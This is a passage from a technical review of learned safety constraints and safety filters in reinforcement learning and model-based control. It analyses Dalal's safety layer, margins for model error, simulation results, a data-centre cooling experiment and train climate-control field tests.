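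A model fitted to the most recent 500 transitions is local in time but not necessarily in state. An episode of the pendulum task lasts 200 steps, so the fit averages over two and a half episodes, in which the pendulum may have moved far from its current position. A shorter window would reduce this error but would provide too little data for the humanoid robot, which has 376 state variables and 17 actions. Each row of its model has 393 coefficients, and 500 transitions are barely enough to estimate them. If the controller has settled down, its recent actions may also vary too little to reveal their effects.

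### Action coefficients that vary with the state

The effect of an action often depends on the state. For example, a given flow of water at 10 degrees removes about twice as much heat from air at 30 degrees as from air at 20. A single linear model averages over these differences, whereas a control-affine model, like the one by Dalal and colleagues, can have different action coefficients in each state.

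In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a control-affine model on a million logged transitions before the agent starts acting, because earlier work had reported unstable training with such models. The model predicts the change in state as f(x) + g(x)u, where neural networks supply f and g. Another output estimates the size of the random noise in each state. They train several networks and average their outputs. A safety filter then applies the control barrier condition from the first section to the averaged prediction, with a margin proportional to the averaged noise estimate. When no action satisfies the condition, the filter can relax it at a penalty.

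On three simulated robots with speed limits, the control-affine model fitted about as well as an unrestricted neural network. Narava and colleagues compared their agent with three methods that limit the expected safety cost, using five random seeds and a million training steps for each. Their agent had fewer violations on all three robots, though not zero, and earned comparable rewards. One other method earned more on two robots but broke the limits much more often. The model in their agent's filter had also learned from the million logged transitions, whereas the other methods don't use a model.

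The margin accounts for noise but not for disagreement between the networks, so it may not widen where the log has no data and their predictions differ. If one network predicts a change of +1 and another a change of −1, the average is 0, and the margin is the same as if both had predicted 0. The published formula also subtracts the margin from every predicted state variable. This is cautious for a lower limit, but it loosens an upper limit, such as a speed limit, for which the margin must be added instead.

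No control-affine model can represent the cooling unit whose response follows 1 − exp(−u), because that response is nonlinear in the action u. The model could learn a different slope for each room temperature, but each slope would still be wrong at high flows. Control-affine models suit many mechanical systems better, since acceleration changes in proportion to the applied force or torque.

### Regression on nonlinear features

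Least squares requires a model that is linear in its coefficients, but the model can be nonlinear in the measurements. A designer can therefore add rows for squares, products or exponentials of the measurements to the matrix M, and the formula from the first section still gives the solution. With exp(−u) as a feature, the fit describes the cooling unit correctly at every flow, even if the log only contains flows up to 0.3.

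This works because the feature has the right shape. With u and u² instead, a very long log from 0 to 0.3 gives a parabola that is off by less than 0.001 within that range, so testing it on held-out rows from the same range would hardly reveal the error. At u = 1.5, however, it predicts 0.52 degrees of cooling instead of 0.78. The parabola turns downwards above a flow of about 1.15, where the model predicts that more water cools the room less. A filter that relies on it there would have the wrong sign on the action coefficient.

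Schoellig and colleagues show the favourable case with a simulated car on hilly ground. They fit the ground's height with periodic features that match its true shape, and the predictions and uncertainty estimates remain reliable across a stretch with no measurements. The features, not the data, determine the model's predictions there.

Koopman methods look for features that themselves evolve linearly, so that a linear model can predict several steps ahead. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, use an example with two variables. Apart from noise, it follows

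p′ = 0.9p
q′ = 0.9(q − p²).

The second equation is nonlinear, but if the designer adds r = p² as a feature, all three variables follow linear equations, with r′ = 0.81r and q′ = 0.9q − 0.9r.

Few systems become exactly linear with a finite list of features. If p′ were 0.9p − 0.1p², predicting p² would require p³ and p⁴, predicting those would require still higher powers, and so on without end. Adding an action u, so that p′ = 0.9p + u, makes the new feature follow r′ = 0.81r + 1.8pu + u², which is no longer linear in the action. In practice designers cut the list short or train a neural network to choose the features, so the linear model is again an approximation. The controllers in the previous section that stabilised their own models but not the simulated systems used learned features of this kind.

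### Keeping the system where the model is reliable

A filter can keep the system away from states and actions for which the model is unreliable, instead of relying on a better model. The simplest version allows only actions within the radius √(2m/L), or only those within the range of the log. That may leave too few actions. At a flow of 0.3, the cooling unit removes 0.26 degrees, so a filter that never exceeds the logged flows would let the room overheat whenever it needs 0.7. The permitted region therefore has to grow as new data come in.

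*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does this with a group of neural networks that predict a probability distribution for the next state. The paper treats the model as reliable where the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread, stays below a threshold. Like a learned constraint, the filter allows the actions on one side of a flat boundary, but another neural network chooses the boundary for each state.

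They train this second network entirely inside the learned model, so its mistakes do no damage. It receives a reward for every step in which the simulated system stays both safe and in the reliable region, and a large penalty for leaving. Another term in the training objective discourages it from ruling out more actions than necessary. Once the filter passes a test in the model, the agent trains in the real environment (also a simulator in their experiments) with the filter switched on. The new data improve the model, the reliable region grows, and the cycle repeats.

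Eisele and colleagues tested the method with ten random seeds on a cart with a pole and on a two-legged walking robot with 17 state variables and six actions. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than each of the three methods they compared it with, and at most one per run on the cart. It also earned the highest reward of the safe methods on the cart and matched the better ones on the walking robot, though a method that ignored safety earned more on both tasks. The reliable region grew much more on the cart than on the walking robot, and they name exploration in systems with many variables as a limitation.

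The method needs a definition of failure and an initial set of data, and Eisele and colleagues count only the failures that happen after that data is collected. It also depends on the uncertainty estimate being high wherever the model is wrong. Models that share a wrong assumption can agree and still be wrong. For example, if a designer fitted a hundred lines to resampled versions of the 40,000 rows with flows up to 0.3, nearly all of them would predict between 1.28 and 1.32 degrees of cooling at u = 1.5. Neural networks usually disagree more outside their data, but this isn't guaranteed.

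### Predicting several steps directly

When a one-step model is applied repeatedly to predict several steps ahead, its errors carry forward. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, point out that these errors also change the model's later inputs, which then no longer resemble its training data. An alternative is to fit a separate model for each horizon, such as one that predicts the temperature five steps ahead from the current reading and the five planned actions. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, reported that a model of this type led to better actions in reinforcement learning than a repeated one-step model.

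Direct prediction isn't always better than feeding a one-step model's predictions back into it. *Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches mathematically. Their 2026 paper adds a compromise, a one-step model fitted to minimise the total error over all horizons when its predictions are fed back. In their analysis the system is linear, but the model has the wrong form because the sensors don't show the full state.

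A noisy thermometer shows the effect. Suppose that the deviation of a room's temperature from its average shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, apart from random disturbances, and that a fifth of the variance in the readings is sensor noise. The best one-step forecast multiplies the measured deviation by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because part of the deviation is probably noise. Repeating this forecast five times gives a factor of 0.72⁵ = 0.19, which corrects for the sensor noise five times. Only the initial reading needs this correction, so the right factor is 0.9⁵ × 0.8 = 0.47, which a direct five-step fit finds. The compromise model, trained on horizons one to five, has a coefficient of about 0.84 and a five-step factor of 0.41. If the reading is one degree above average, the repeated model's five-step prediction is 0.28 degrees below the best forecast, which is an error in the unsafe direction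 when the constraint is an upper limit.

Somalwar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the direct models never have a larger total error than the compromise, and the compromise never has a larger one than the repeated one-step model. Direct fitting finds the best of all linear predictors for each horizon, while the compromise is the best of only those that result from repeating a single one-step model. The usual one-step fit also belongs to this smaller group, but it minimizes only the error after one step. This reasoning doesn't depend on why the model is wrong, so it also applies to a linear fit of a nonlinear system, provided that the new states and actions are distributed like those in the log.

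If the linear model is correct and the sensors measure the full state, the order reverses. All three methods then approach the true dynamics as the log grows, but the repeated one-step model has the smallest error on a long log. It has fewer coefficients to estimate than the direct models. With one state, one action and a horizon of five, it has 2, while the direct models in the paper have 30. The compromise also has 2, but it fits them to errors that contain noise accumulated over several steps.

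Simulations supported both results. In one test, Somalwar and colleagues used the nonlinear system with p and q above and averaged over 200 logs of 300 steps. The repeated one-step model had the lowest error when it received all the features, including p², without sensor noise, but the direct models had the lowest error when only a noisy measurement of q was available. In a separate linear example with a hidden state and a planning horizon of 20 steps, only the controller built from direct predictions stabilised the system.

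For a filter that looks one step ahead, the direct and repeated models are identical. If the error comes from a hidden state, a designer can also add past readings to the predictors, as Lazic and colleagues did for the data centre. Neither a direct model nor past readings help with actions outside the logged range. A direct five-step model fitted to flows between 0 and 0.3 would still predict far too much cooling at a flow of 1.5.

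## What simulation experiments found when learned constraints were enforced

The filter by Dalal and colleagues, called a safety layer, is one of the simplest learned constraints. It predicts only one step ahead and makes no allowance for errors in its model. None of the proofs above covers such a filter, yet in simulation the agents that used it never broke a limit. This was partly because of the log and partly because of how Dalal and colleagues set the limits.

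### How the layer corrects an action

The layer uses the model from the first section, c(x′) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u, where c is the safety quantity and a neural network g supplies the action coefficients. Training minimises the sum of (c(x′) − c(x) − g(x)·u)² over the logged transitions. Each limit has its own network, and ten hidden neurons were enough for every task. Dalal and colleagues fit the networks once, before the agent started to learn, and found no benefit from refitting them while the agent learned.

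If the prediction for a proposed action u exceeds the limit C, the layer calculates a multiplier λ and shifts the action:

λ = (c + g·u − C) / (g·g), corrected action = u − λg.

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. Subtracting λg from the action lowers the prediction by λ(g·g), which equals that excess. If the prediction is within the limit, λ is zero and the action does not change.

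For example, suppose c is 0.85, the limit is 0.9, g is (0.1, 0.05) and the agent proposes the action (1, 0.5). The prediction is 0.85 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.975, which is 0.075 over the limit. Dividing this excess by g·g = 0.0125 gives a multiplier of 6, so the corrected action is (1 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.3) = (0.4, 0.2), which brings the prediction down to 0.9. The first component changes twice as much as the second because it has twice the effect on the safety quantity.

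The formula ignores the allowed range of the actions. If c were 1.05, the same proposal would become (−1.2, −0.6). On a machine whose actions can't go below −1, clipping the first component to −1 gives a prediction of 0.92, which is still above the limit. A solver that includes the range would have found the action (−1, −1), which meets the limit.

### Four simulated tasks

In two tasks, a ball must follow a target that jumps to a new random place every two seconds. The agent sets the ball's velocity directly, along a line in one task and in three dimensions in the other. In the other two tasks, a spaceship must reach a fixed target by firing its thrusters, either in a corridor between two walls or in an arena with four. The distance to each wall is a safety quantity with its own limit, and an episode ends if the ball or ship crosses a boundary.

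For each task, Dalal and colleagues logged 1,000 episodes of random actions from random starting positions. They then trained agents with ten random seeds, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. After every training episode they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

The experiments compared the layer with the same agent without any protection and with an agent that received a penalty for coming close to a boundary. Six widths were tried for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and the final comparison used the best one for each task.

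No evaluation episode ended in a violation when agents used the layer, in any task or with any seed. With penalties instead of the layer, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every width, and the best width varied between tasks without a clear pattern. In the spaceship tasks, the penalties made learning worse, and only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target. This is partly because the agent earns 1,000 points at the target and nothing elsewhere, so an agent whose episodes keep ending at a wall rarely finds the reward.

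Penalties have also proved unreliable in more recent work. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ten trained models per method on a task that involves tracking a position, a speed and a heading. A method with a fixed penalty and one that adjusts the penalty's weight during training both tracked well in some episodes, but the worst of each method's ten models did not complete a single episode safely.

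The count of zero constraint violations in Dalal's experiments excludes any that occurred during collection of the logged data. Random actions during collection could also take the ball or the ship across a boundary, which ended the episode. The agents trained with penalties had no such data to learn from.

### Momentum and the slack in the limits

The model's lack of a drift term hardly matters for the ball, because an action of zero stops it. But a spaceship keeps moving with its engines off, while the model predicts that it will stay where it is.

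Dalal and colleagues made up for this by tightening the limits. The ball may move between 0 and 1 in each direction, but the layer starts correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. In the spaceship tasks, where the corridor is 1 wide, the layer starts correcting 0.05 from each wall. They chose these values by hand to leave enough room to avoid the walls despite inertia, and did not derive them from the model's error.

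An invented spaceship shows how this works. It has a wall at position 1, a tightened limit of 0.95 and a thrust u between −1 and 1, and it follows

velocity′ = velocity + 0.1u
position′ = position + 0.1·velocity′

so that a unit of thrust changes the next position by 0.01. The ship is at 0.94, moving towards the wall at a velocity of 0.25, and the agent proposes to leave the engines off. The layer predicts that the ship will stay at 0.94 and does nothing, so the ship drifts to 0.965. It is now 0.015 past the tightened limit, and the layer demands a thrust of −1.5, of which the engine can deliver −1. The ship slows down, reaches 0.98 and then 0.985, and turns back.

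At a velocity of 0.4, the ship drifts to 0.98 in the first step and hits the wall in the second, even though the layer applies full reverse thrust. A slack of 0.05 is enough in this example for velocities up to about 0.26. The slack must therefore cover both the drift before the layer reacts and the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. The layer's success on the spaceship tasks shows that the agents approached the walls slowly enough for a slack of 0.05, but it is little evidence that the same slack would work for faster ships.

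The slack also reduced performance less in these tasks than it would in many plants. In the three-dimensional ball task, it removes almost half of the permitted volume, since 0.8³ is 0.51. But the target always stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so a good agent has no reason to go near even the tightened limits. By contrast, an energy-saving program that keeps a room at its temperature limit would use more energy for every tenth of a degree of slack.

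### A log with a better fit and a worse filter

Dalal and colleagues also tried a log in which the agent drew one random action at the start of each episode and kept it until the end. The networks had lower validation error with this log than with one in which the agent drew a new random action at every step, but the resulting safety layer performed worse. They call this counter-intuitive and conclude that the variety of the logged actions matters more than the validation error. They give no figures or detailed explanation.

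A likely explanation, though only an inference, is that holding the action constant makes the velocity depend on it. If the invented spaceship starts at rest and keeps a thrust of u, its velocity after nine steps is 0.9u, and the next step moves it by 0.1u. A model fitted to such steps can predict them perfectly with an action coefficient of 0.1, ten times the true value of 0.01. The coefficient is too large because most of the movement comes from the thrust in the nine earlier steps.

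With a new random thrust at every step, the current velocity is unrelated to the next action. The drift therefore becomes noise in the fit, which makes its errors larger. But the action coefficient, which the filter depends on, is close to 0.01. This is the excitation problem again, and testing on held-out episodes with constant actions can't detect it.

The inflated coefficient makes the layer brake too gently. When the ship is at 0.965 with a velocity of 0.25, a layer with a coefficient of 0.1 calculates that a thrust of −0.15 will bring it back to 0.95, but the ship moves on to 0.989. The layer then outputs a thrust of −0.385, and the ship hits the wall. With the correct coefficient, the ship would have stopped at 0.985.

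Constant actions may also have done harm in other ways. For example, a ship under constant thrust soon reaches a wall, so the log may contain few slow approaches. Whatever the cause, the finding limits the claim that the method can learn from arbitrary logs. Dalal and colleagues report results only for logs of random actions and leave logs typical of real plants to future work.

### Several limits at once

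When a proposed action breaks several limits, the layer calculates a multiplier for each limit and applies only the correction with the largest multiplier. Dalal and colleagues present a proof, which has a gap, that this is optimal if at most one limit is active, meaning that the best corrected action lies exactly on the boundary of at most one limit.

For example, suppose a single action u has the limits u ≤ 0.5 and 0.1u ≤ 0.08, the second of which allows u up to 0.8. If the proposed action is 1, the multipliers are 0.5 and 2. The layer corrects for the second limit because its multiplier is larger, which sets u to 0.8 and breaks the first limit. The correct action is 0.5. Only the first limit is active there, so the formula fails even though the assumption holds. This happens because the proof evaluates the other limits at the corrected action, but the formula calculates their multipliers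 from the proposed one.

The multipliers also depend on the units, so measuring one distance in kilometres and another in metres can change which limit the layer chooses. Choosing the limit that requires the largest change in the action, λ times the length of g, solves both problems as long as only one limit is active. In the ball and spaceship tasks, every safety quantity is a distance on the same scale, so the mistake probably made little difference. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), the assumption is instead that at most one limit is violated at any time. Under that assumption the layer can't choose the wrong limit, but a power grid has many limits that a single action could break at once.

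In a corner, two limits can be active at once. If the ball is at the tightened limit in two directions and the agent keeps pushing it into the corner, the layer corrects one direction and the ball overshoots in the other. At the next step the second excess is larger, so the layer corrects that one and the ball overshoots in the first direction. Because the corrections alternate, the ball never goes more than one step's movement past either tightened limit. This may be why Dalal and colleagues saw no problems in corners, but it prevents violations only if the slack is larger than that movement.

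They suggest two other ways to handle several limits. One is to solve the full optimisation problem, either with a general solver or by trying every combination of limits that could be active. The other is to train one network on the smallest of several distances. This second method gave similar results when they used it to combine two limits in their simplest task, but they leave combining more than a few to future work.

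### Later uses of the layer

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of tests for autonomous driving, includes its own version of the safety layer. It combines all safety costs into one number, so the closed-form correction applies without assumptions about the other limits. It fits the linear model while the agent learns, because an agent that improves meets situations the log doesn't cover. It also has a warm-up period to avoid meaningless corrections from a model fitted to little data. Dalal and colleagues had found no benefit in continued fitting, perhaps because their random starting positions already covered most of the small spaces in their tasks.

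The power-systems review reports that safety layers are widely used in its field, for instance in deciding how much power each generator should produce. It warns that a linear approximation may miss the dynamics of highly nonlinear systems and that solving the optimization problem at every step can take a lot of computation.

Delayed effects are harder to handle because a layer that predicts only one step ahead can't correct for them. The filter by Ambadkar and colleagues therefore plans several steps ahead.

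A filter also affects what the agent learns. In the numerical example above, the proposals (0.6, 0.3) and (1, 0.5) both become (0.4, 0.2), so they earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two designs. In one, the agent treats the filter as part of the environment. In the other, which Dalal and colleagues use, the filter is part of the agent, and training calculates how a change in the proposal changes the corrected action. Moving the proposal in the direction of the correction doesn't change the corrected action, so the agent gets no signal to move its proposals back towards the safe side.

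In their experiments, aliasing did more harm in the second design, but with a suitable remedy, such as a penalty on the distance between proposed and corrected actions, that design matched or outperformed the first across a range of tasks. Their filters used invariant sets instead of a learned one-step constraint, but any filter that picks the closest safe action causes the same aliasing.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) tests whether to train a controller with its safety layer or add the layer afterwards. The layer keeps a simulated drone's acceleration inside an ellipse as it flies through narrow mazes. With the smallest training set, drones trained with the layer reached the goal 102 times, compared with 60 for drones given it after training. With more training data, drones given it afterwards reached the goal more often. However,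 in one narrow bend, adding the layer afterwards made the drone stop. The ellipse limits braking and forward acceleration together, so correcting one can leave no room for the other.

### Experiments that leave out the theoretical margin

Dalal and colleagues had no theoretical margin to apply. Two more recent papers derive or require one, and then report good results without it.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that learns the dynamics while it operates. Its model is a probability distribution over possible dynamics, which narrows as data come in. The theory requires every plan to stay within the limits under all models in a confidence set and to end in a region already known to be safe. Because a computer can't check infinitely many models, the controller draws a finite sample and plans for all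 of them at once. To keep the safety guarantee, the designer must tighten the limits by an amount that depends on the sample's size.

The experiments left out this tightening and instead used enough samples to cover the possible trajectories well. They used 50 models for a pendulum and 15 each for a drone following a heart-shaped path and a car on a track. The drone and the car had no violations across ten random seeds per task.

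A counting argument like the one for held-out errors gives a rough idea of how much protection 15 models provide. If the distribution is correct, the true system is like one more draw from it. For a plan fixed in advance, the probability that the true system comes closer to a limit than all 15 samples is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. With 50 samples it is about 2 per cent. The real probability could be higher, because the planner chooses its plan using the samples and may pick one that is safe for them but not for the true system. But even if the true system comes closer than every sample, it breaks a limit only if the plan left too little room. The controller also replans after one or two steps of a 31-step plan, so it never carries out most of each plan.

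In the pendulum simulation, a controller that never updated its model had to allow for so many possible dynamics that it avoided high angular velocities and stayed far from the best trajectory. Prajapat and colleagues also acknowledge that their worst-case bound on the noise may be conservative.

Huang and colleagues instead plan with SAD-Flower, in which a neural network gradually turns random numbers into a complete trajectory, and a correction during this process pushes the planned states and actions inside their limits. To allow for errors in the learned dynamics, they propose a barrier condition with a margin proportional to the accumulated error described in the section on proofs. Their formula replaces a with L, the largest factor by which the model can amplify a difference between two states in one step. They mention tightening the limits as an alternative.

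As printed, the robust condition's margin for model error has the wrong sign, so it loosens the condition. The paper describes the resulting problem as a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem, but this is true only with the opposite sign. The paper also states that its implementation uses the robust condition, yet it describes the controller as one that "would be obtained" and reports reliable results without additional tightening. The experiments clearly had no tightened limits, but it is unclear whether they had any margin for model error.

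One test comes close to measuring how accurate the model has to be. The dynamics model for a one-legged hopping robot was trained on smaller and smaller parts of a log, and the test measured how far the planned torso height exceeded its limit of 1.6.

| Share of the log | Average violation in the plan | Mismatch between plan and dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
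| 1% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The violations in the table are for planned heights, which the method directly pushes below the limit. The robot can still jump above the limit when it carries out the plan if the learned model was wrong about what the actions do. So although the model could apparently lose 99 per cent of its data without harm, the table doesn't show how much model error the robot could tolerate. In the same task, three versions of a competing planner had average violations of 0.01 to 0.02 even with the limit tightened to 1.5, so tightening the limit is not always enough.

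Such experiments succeed without the full margin partly because worst-case bounds assume that every error is as large as possible and pushes in the same direction. Over 31 steps with L = 1, the bound is 31 times the one-step error. Independent errors of that size with random signs add up to only about √31, or 5.6, times the one-step error. A designer who expects random errors could reasonably consider the proof's margin more than five times too wide.

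If the controller keeps pushing in one direction, a wrong action coefficient produces errors with the same sign at every step rather than random signs, which makes the worst case realistic. The spaceship with the inflated coefficient hit the wall this way because each braking command was too weak. In the tasks tested without margins, the errors were small enough to fit in the remaining room, but those results don't give a general factor by which a designer may shrink a margin.

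### What a simulator leaves out

Ten training runs without a violation are also limited evidence of safety. If 26 per cent of all runs contained a violation, ten clean runs would still happen about one time in twenty. Pooling the 40 runs from all four of Dalal's tasks lowers the 26 per cent to about 7 per cent, but only if the tasks are equally risky. More seeds would narrow the range of plausible violation rates, and they are easy to run in simulation.

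Running more simulations does not test conditions missing from the simulator. The same equations generated both the logged data and the tests, so the tests did not include changes such as a worn fan or a clogged filter. In the ball tasks, the agent saw the target's position with some noise, but the safety quantities were exact. A thermometer that reads 0.1 degrees too low would shift every prediction error by 0.1 degrees in the unsafe direction, and neither the safety layer nor a held-out test using the same thermometer would detect it.

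The log is the hardest part to reproduce on a real plant. In simulation, a thousand ball episodes of up to 30 seconds give up to about eight hours of random actions, and each crash requires only a reset. In a data centre, the operators would have to limit the random changes to a range they already trust, or rely on a cautious backup controller to take over when the temperature rises too far. Dalal and colleagues assume that real plants have such a backup, but it would cut off the log near the limit, where the layer most needs data.

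## What a working data centre showed

Lazic and colleagues logged random actions on the server floor of a large commercial data centre, fitted a linear model to the log and used the model to control the cooling. They repeated the test with models fitted to two other logs from the same floor, so their results show how much the choice of log matters in practice.

### The plant and its old controllers

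The floor has many dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a water valve, and the server racks stand in rows between alternating cold and hot aisles. Besides keeping the cold-aisle temperature below its upper bound, the cooling system must keep the air pressure lower in the hot aisle than in the cold one, so that cool air flows through the racks and the servers can run their own fans less. Operation is cheapest close to the bounds on temperature and pressure, because cooling beyond what they require wastes power and water.

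Before the experiment, each unit had its own hand-tuned controller, which regulated the pressure at nearby sensors and the temperature of the air leaving the unit. These controllers did not regulate the cold-aisle temperature, which responds slowly and depends on several units. Because the controllers worked independently, some units could be nearly idle while others ran at full capacity. A supervisory program used rules of thumb to rebalance them.

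The linear model from the first section covers all the units together. Its formula for one cold-aisle temperature uses five past values each of up to three cold-aisle temperatures, six fan speeds and six leaving-air temperatures, so it has up to 75 coefficients. Three hours of data contain only 360 steps of 30 seconds. Sharing coefficients between places with the same layout helps because each place adds its own 360 rows to the fit.

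The valves are not among these predictors. Opening a valve cools the air leaving its unit, and that air cools the aisle one step later. The valve's action coefficient would therefore be zero in a constraint on the next cold-aisle temperature alone, so a filter that looks one step ahead could use only the fans. The controller has to plan at least two steps ahead to use the valves.

### Three hours of random settings

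During exploration, the program varied each fan and valve setting in its own random walk. Every 30 seconds, it added a random number between −Δ and Δ to the current setting and limited the result to a safe range. Lazic and colleagues used the old controllers' logs to determine which settings were safe, although those logs covered too narrow a range to fit a good model. Without such logs, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually, a problem that Lu and colleagues formalised.

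A random walk suits a slow plant because it tends to stay high or low for a while, which gives the temperature time to respond. If the program drew a completely new setting every 30 seconds, high and low values would largely cancel out before they had much effect on the temperature. The small steps are also easier on the hardware. The safe range applied only to the settings, and the initial model predicted no change in temperature, so it could not have predicted overheating. In the published reviews of the paper by Lazic and colleagues, one reviewer asked whether they also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration. The paper mentions only the limits on the settings.

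The program updated the model after every step of exploration. Once the controller took over, the program used a new row only if the model's prediction missed by more than twice its typical error on the training data. Otherwise, long stretches of steady operation would have outweighed the three informative hours of exploration. Another reviewer asked the reason for this rule, which can favour noisy data. If the model is correct and its errors are normally distributed, about 5 per cent of rows pass, and these are the noisiest ones, with errors about 2.4 times the usual size. The rule would also let through bad readings from a faulty sensor.

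### What each log was worth

Lazic and colleagues compared three training sets:

- three hours of random exploration
- a week of logs from the old controllers, with 56 times as much data
- three hours under a controller that refitted its model at every step and acted as if it were exactly right, without exploring.

Each resulting model then controlled the floor for about a day. The table gives the average cost, a measure of fan power and water use in arbitrary units. To make the days more comparable, the averages include only data points where the temperature was within 0.25 °C of its target and the pressure was in a similarly narrow band.

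| Incoming water | Server load | Exploration | Week of old logs | Control without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All | All | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |
| Share of data near target | | 85.8% | 77.2% | 87.9% |

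Cooling with the model learned from the week of logs cost 7 per cent more than cooling with the one learned from exploration, and missed its targets more often. Lazic and colleagues explain that the old controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset from the water temperature, so a model could learn that offset instead of the effect of the valves. The difference in cost was 12 per cent with cool water and a low load but only 3 per cent with warm water and a high load, perhaps because the units then had to work hard whatever the model predicted.

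Over all data points, the average cost was almost the same, at 115.9 for the exploration model and 116.6 for the model from the week of logs. Lazic and colleagues do not consider these figures comparable, because the controllers missed their targets by different amounts. Air that is too cold raises the cost because it takes extra cooling, and air that is too warm lowers it. The averages imply a cost of about 150 on the excluded points for the exploration model and about 112 for the model from the logs. The evidence for exploration is therefore that its controller was cheaper when on target and was on target more often, not that it used less energy over the whole day.

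Cooling cost 27 per cent more with the model trained without exploration than with the exploration model, although its controller was near its targets most often. Feedback probably explains both results. If the air gets too warm, the controller detects this within 30 seconds and adds cooling, even if its model is wrong about how much each fan and valve contributes. But it may then use an expensive combination of fans and valves, which temperature feedback doesn't correct. Keeping temperatures near their targets is therefore weak evidence that a model's action coefficients are accurate.

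A reviewer also objected that the incoming water was warmer during this model's test. It was above 20.5 °C for 75 per cent of the data points near target, against 38 per cent in the exploration model's test. The table allows a correction for this. If all three models had faced the four conditions as often as the exploration model did, their average costs would have been 110.2, 118.0 and 137.1. Differences in water temperature and load between the four conditions therefore explain only about a tenth of the gap between 110.2 and 140.4, though differences within each condition may explain more of it.

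No such correction can make up for the short tests. A day provides measurements at 2,880 time steps from dozens of units, but they all reflect the same day's weather and workload. Because each model was tested for only one day, we can't tell how much the cost would vary from day to day with the same model. A difference of 27 per cent is less likely to be due to chance than one of 7 per cent.

### The comparison with the old controllers

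For a fair comparison, Lazic and colleagues gave the exploration model the same temperature target as the old controllers, a fixed offset between leaving air and incoming water. They compared one day under this new controller with a week under the old ones. Near the targets, the new controller's average cost was 116.7, 18 per cent below the old controllers' 142.2. The old controllers held the temperature more closely but ran at a higher pressure difference. They were about 10 per cent cheaper when the water was cool and the load low, but the new controller was 31 per cent cheaper when the water was warm and the load high. This fits the idea that coordinating the units helps most when they have to work hard.

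These figures come from the controller's objective, which squares the fan and valve settings, so they don't measure spending on electricity. In dollars, the new controller cost 6 per cent less than the old ones with the same kind of target, and about 9 per cent less when it regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly. Lazic and colleagues give 9 per cent as the potential saving on floor-level cooling and say that longer experiments are needed to confirm it. Part of the saving comes from letting temperature and pressure run slightly higher. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the experiment as a rigorously documented cost reduction of 17.9 per cent, but that figure is the change in the squared objective.

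### Regulation instead of a hard limit

The experiment shows that a linear model fitted to three hours of varied data can regulate a large plant for a day. It does not test a learned constraint, because only the fan and valve settings had hard limits. The program built these limits into the formula for each setting, so no plan could break them. Temperature and pressure had squared penalties instead, so air 0.2 degrees too cold was penalised as much as air 0.2 degrees too warm.

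A model error that is harmless when regulating to a target can cause violations when enforcing a limit. Suppose the model fitted to the server room in the earlier sections has an action coefficient of −0.6 when the true value is −0.5. A controller that uses this model to aim for a temperature of 1.8 at every step settles at 1.88, which is below the limit of 2, so nobody notices a problem. If it aims for the limit itself, it settles at 2.08 and stays in violation. A target below the limit works like a margin, except that the operators choose it by judgement.

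The published results give a rough idea of how large that distance would have to be. With the exploration model, 14.2 per cent of the data points had a temperature more than 0.25 °C from its target or a pressure outside its band. If the target had been 0.25 °C below the limit, the temperature would have exceeded the limit at no more than that share of points, and probably at fewer, since some of the 14.2 per cent were too cold or had only the pressure outside its band. But even a small fraction of 14.2 per cent would be far more than the 1 in 1,000 from the section on held-out tests. Lazic and colleagues do not report how often or how far the temperature exceeded its upper bound.

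The controller also regulated the median of each local group of sensors, so that one broken sensor could not make it act on a false reading. Applying a safety limit to the median can hide a violation. If two of three neighbouring sensors read one degree below the limit and the third reads one degree above it, the median is within the limit while one rack overheats.

### Field tests in trains and buildings

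More recent field tests with linear models do report violations. *A Data-driven Predictive Control Architecture for Train Thermal Energy Management* (Aboudonia, Estermann and colleagues, 2025) studies double-deck regional trains in Switzerland, where a fixed rule sets each coach's target temperature from the outside temperature and a separate controller tracks it. The paper adds an MPC between the two that can shift the target by up to 2 °C to save energy, while keeping the air on each deck within 1 °C of the original target. This limit is soft, so the MPC can exceed it at a penalty.

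They fitted the linear model to logs from ordinary service. On held-out coaches, its mean absolute error was at most 0.25 °C over an hour, an eighth of the permitted 2 °C band. This test has the weakness described in the section on data, because the target in the logs mostly followed the outside temperature. The held-out error is therefore little evidence of the model's accuracy when the target moves independently of the weather, as it does under the new controller. Drivers can adjust the target by hand, which may have provided some independent variation.

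The tests on real trains avoided the main problem in the data-centre comparison. Each test compared two coaches of the same train at the same time, one with the new controller and one without, so both had the same weather.

| Test | Energy saved | Average hourly violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling, standard settings | 28% | 0.017 °C |
| Cooling, tightened upper limit | 20% | 0.001 °C |
| Cooling, more weight on energy | 35% | 0.061 °C |
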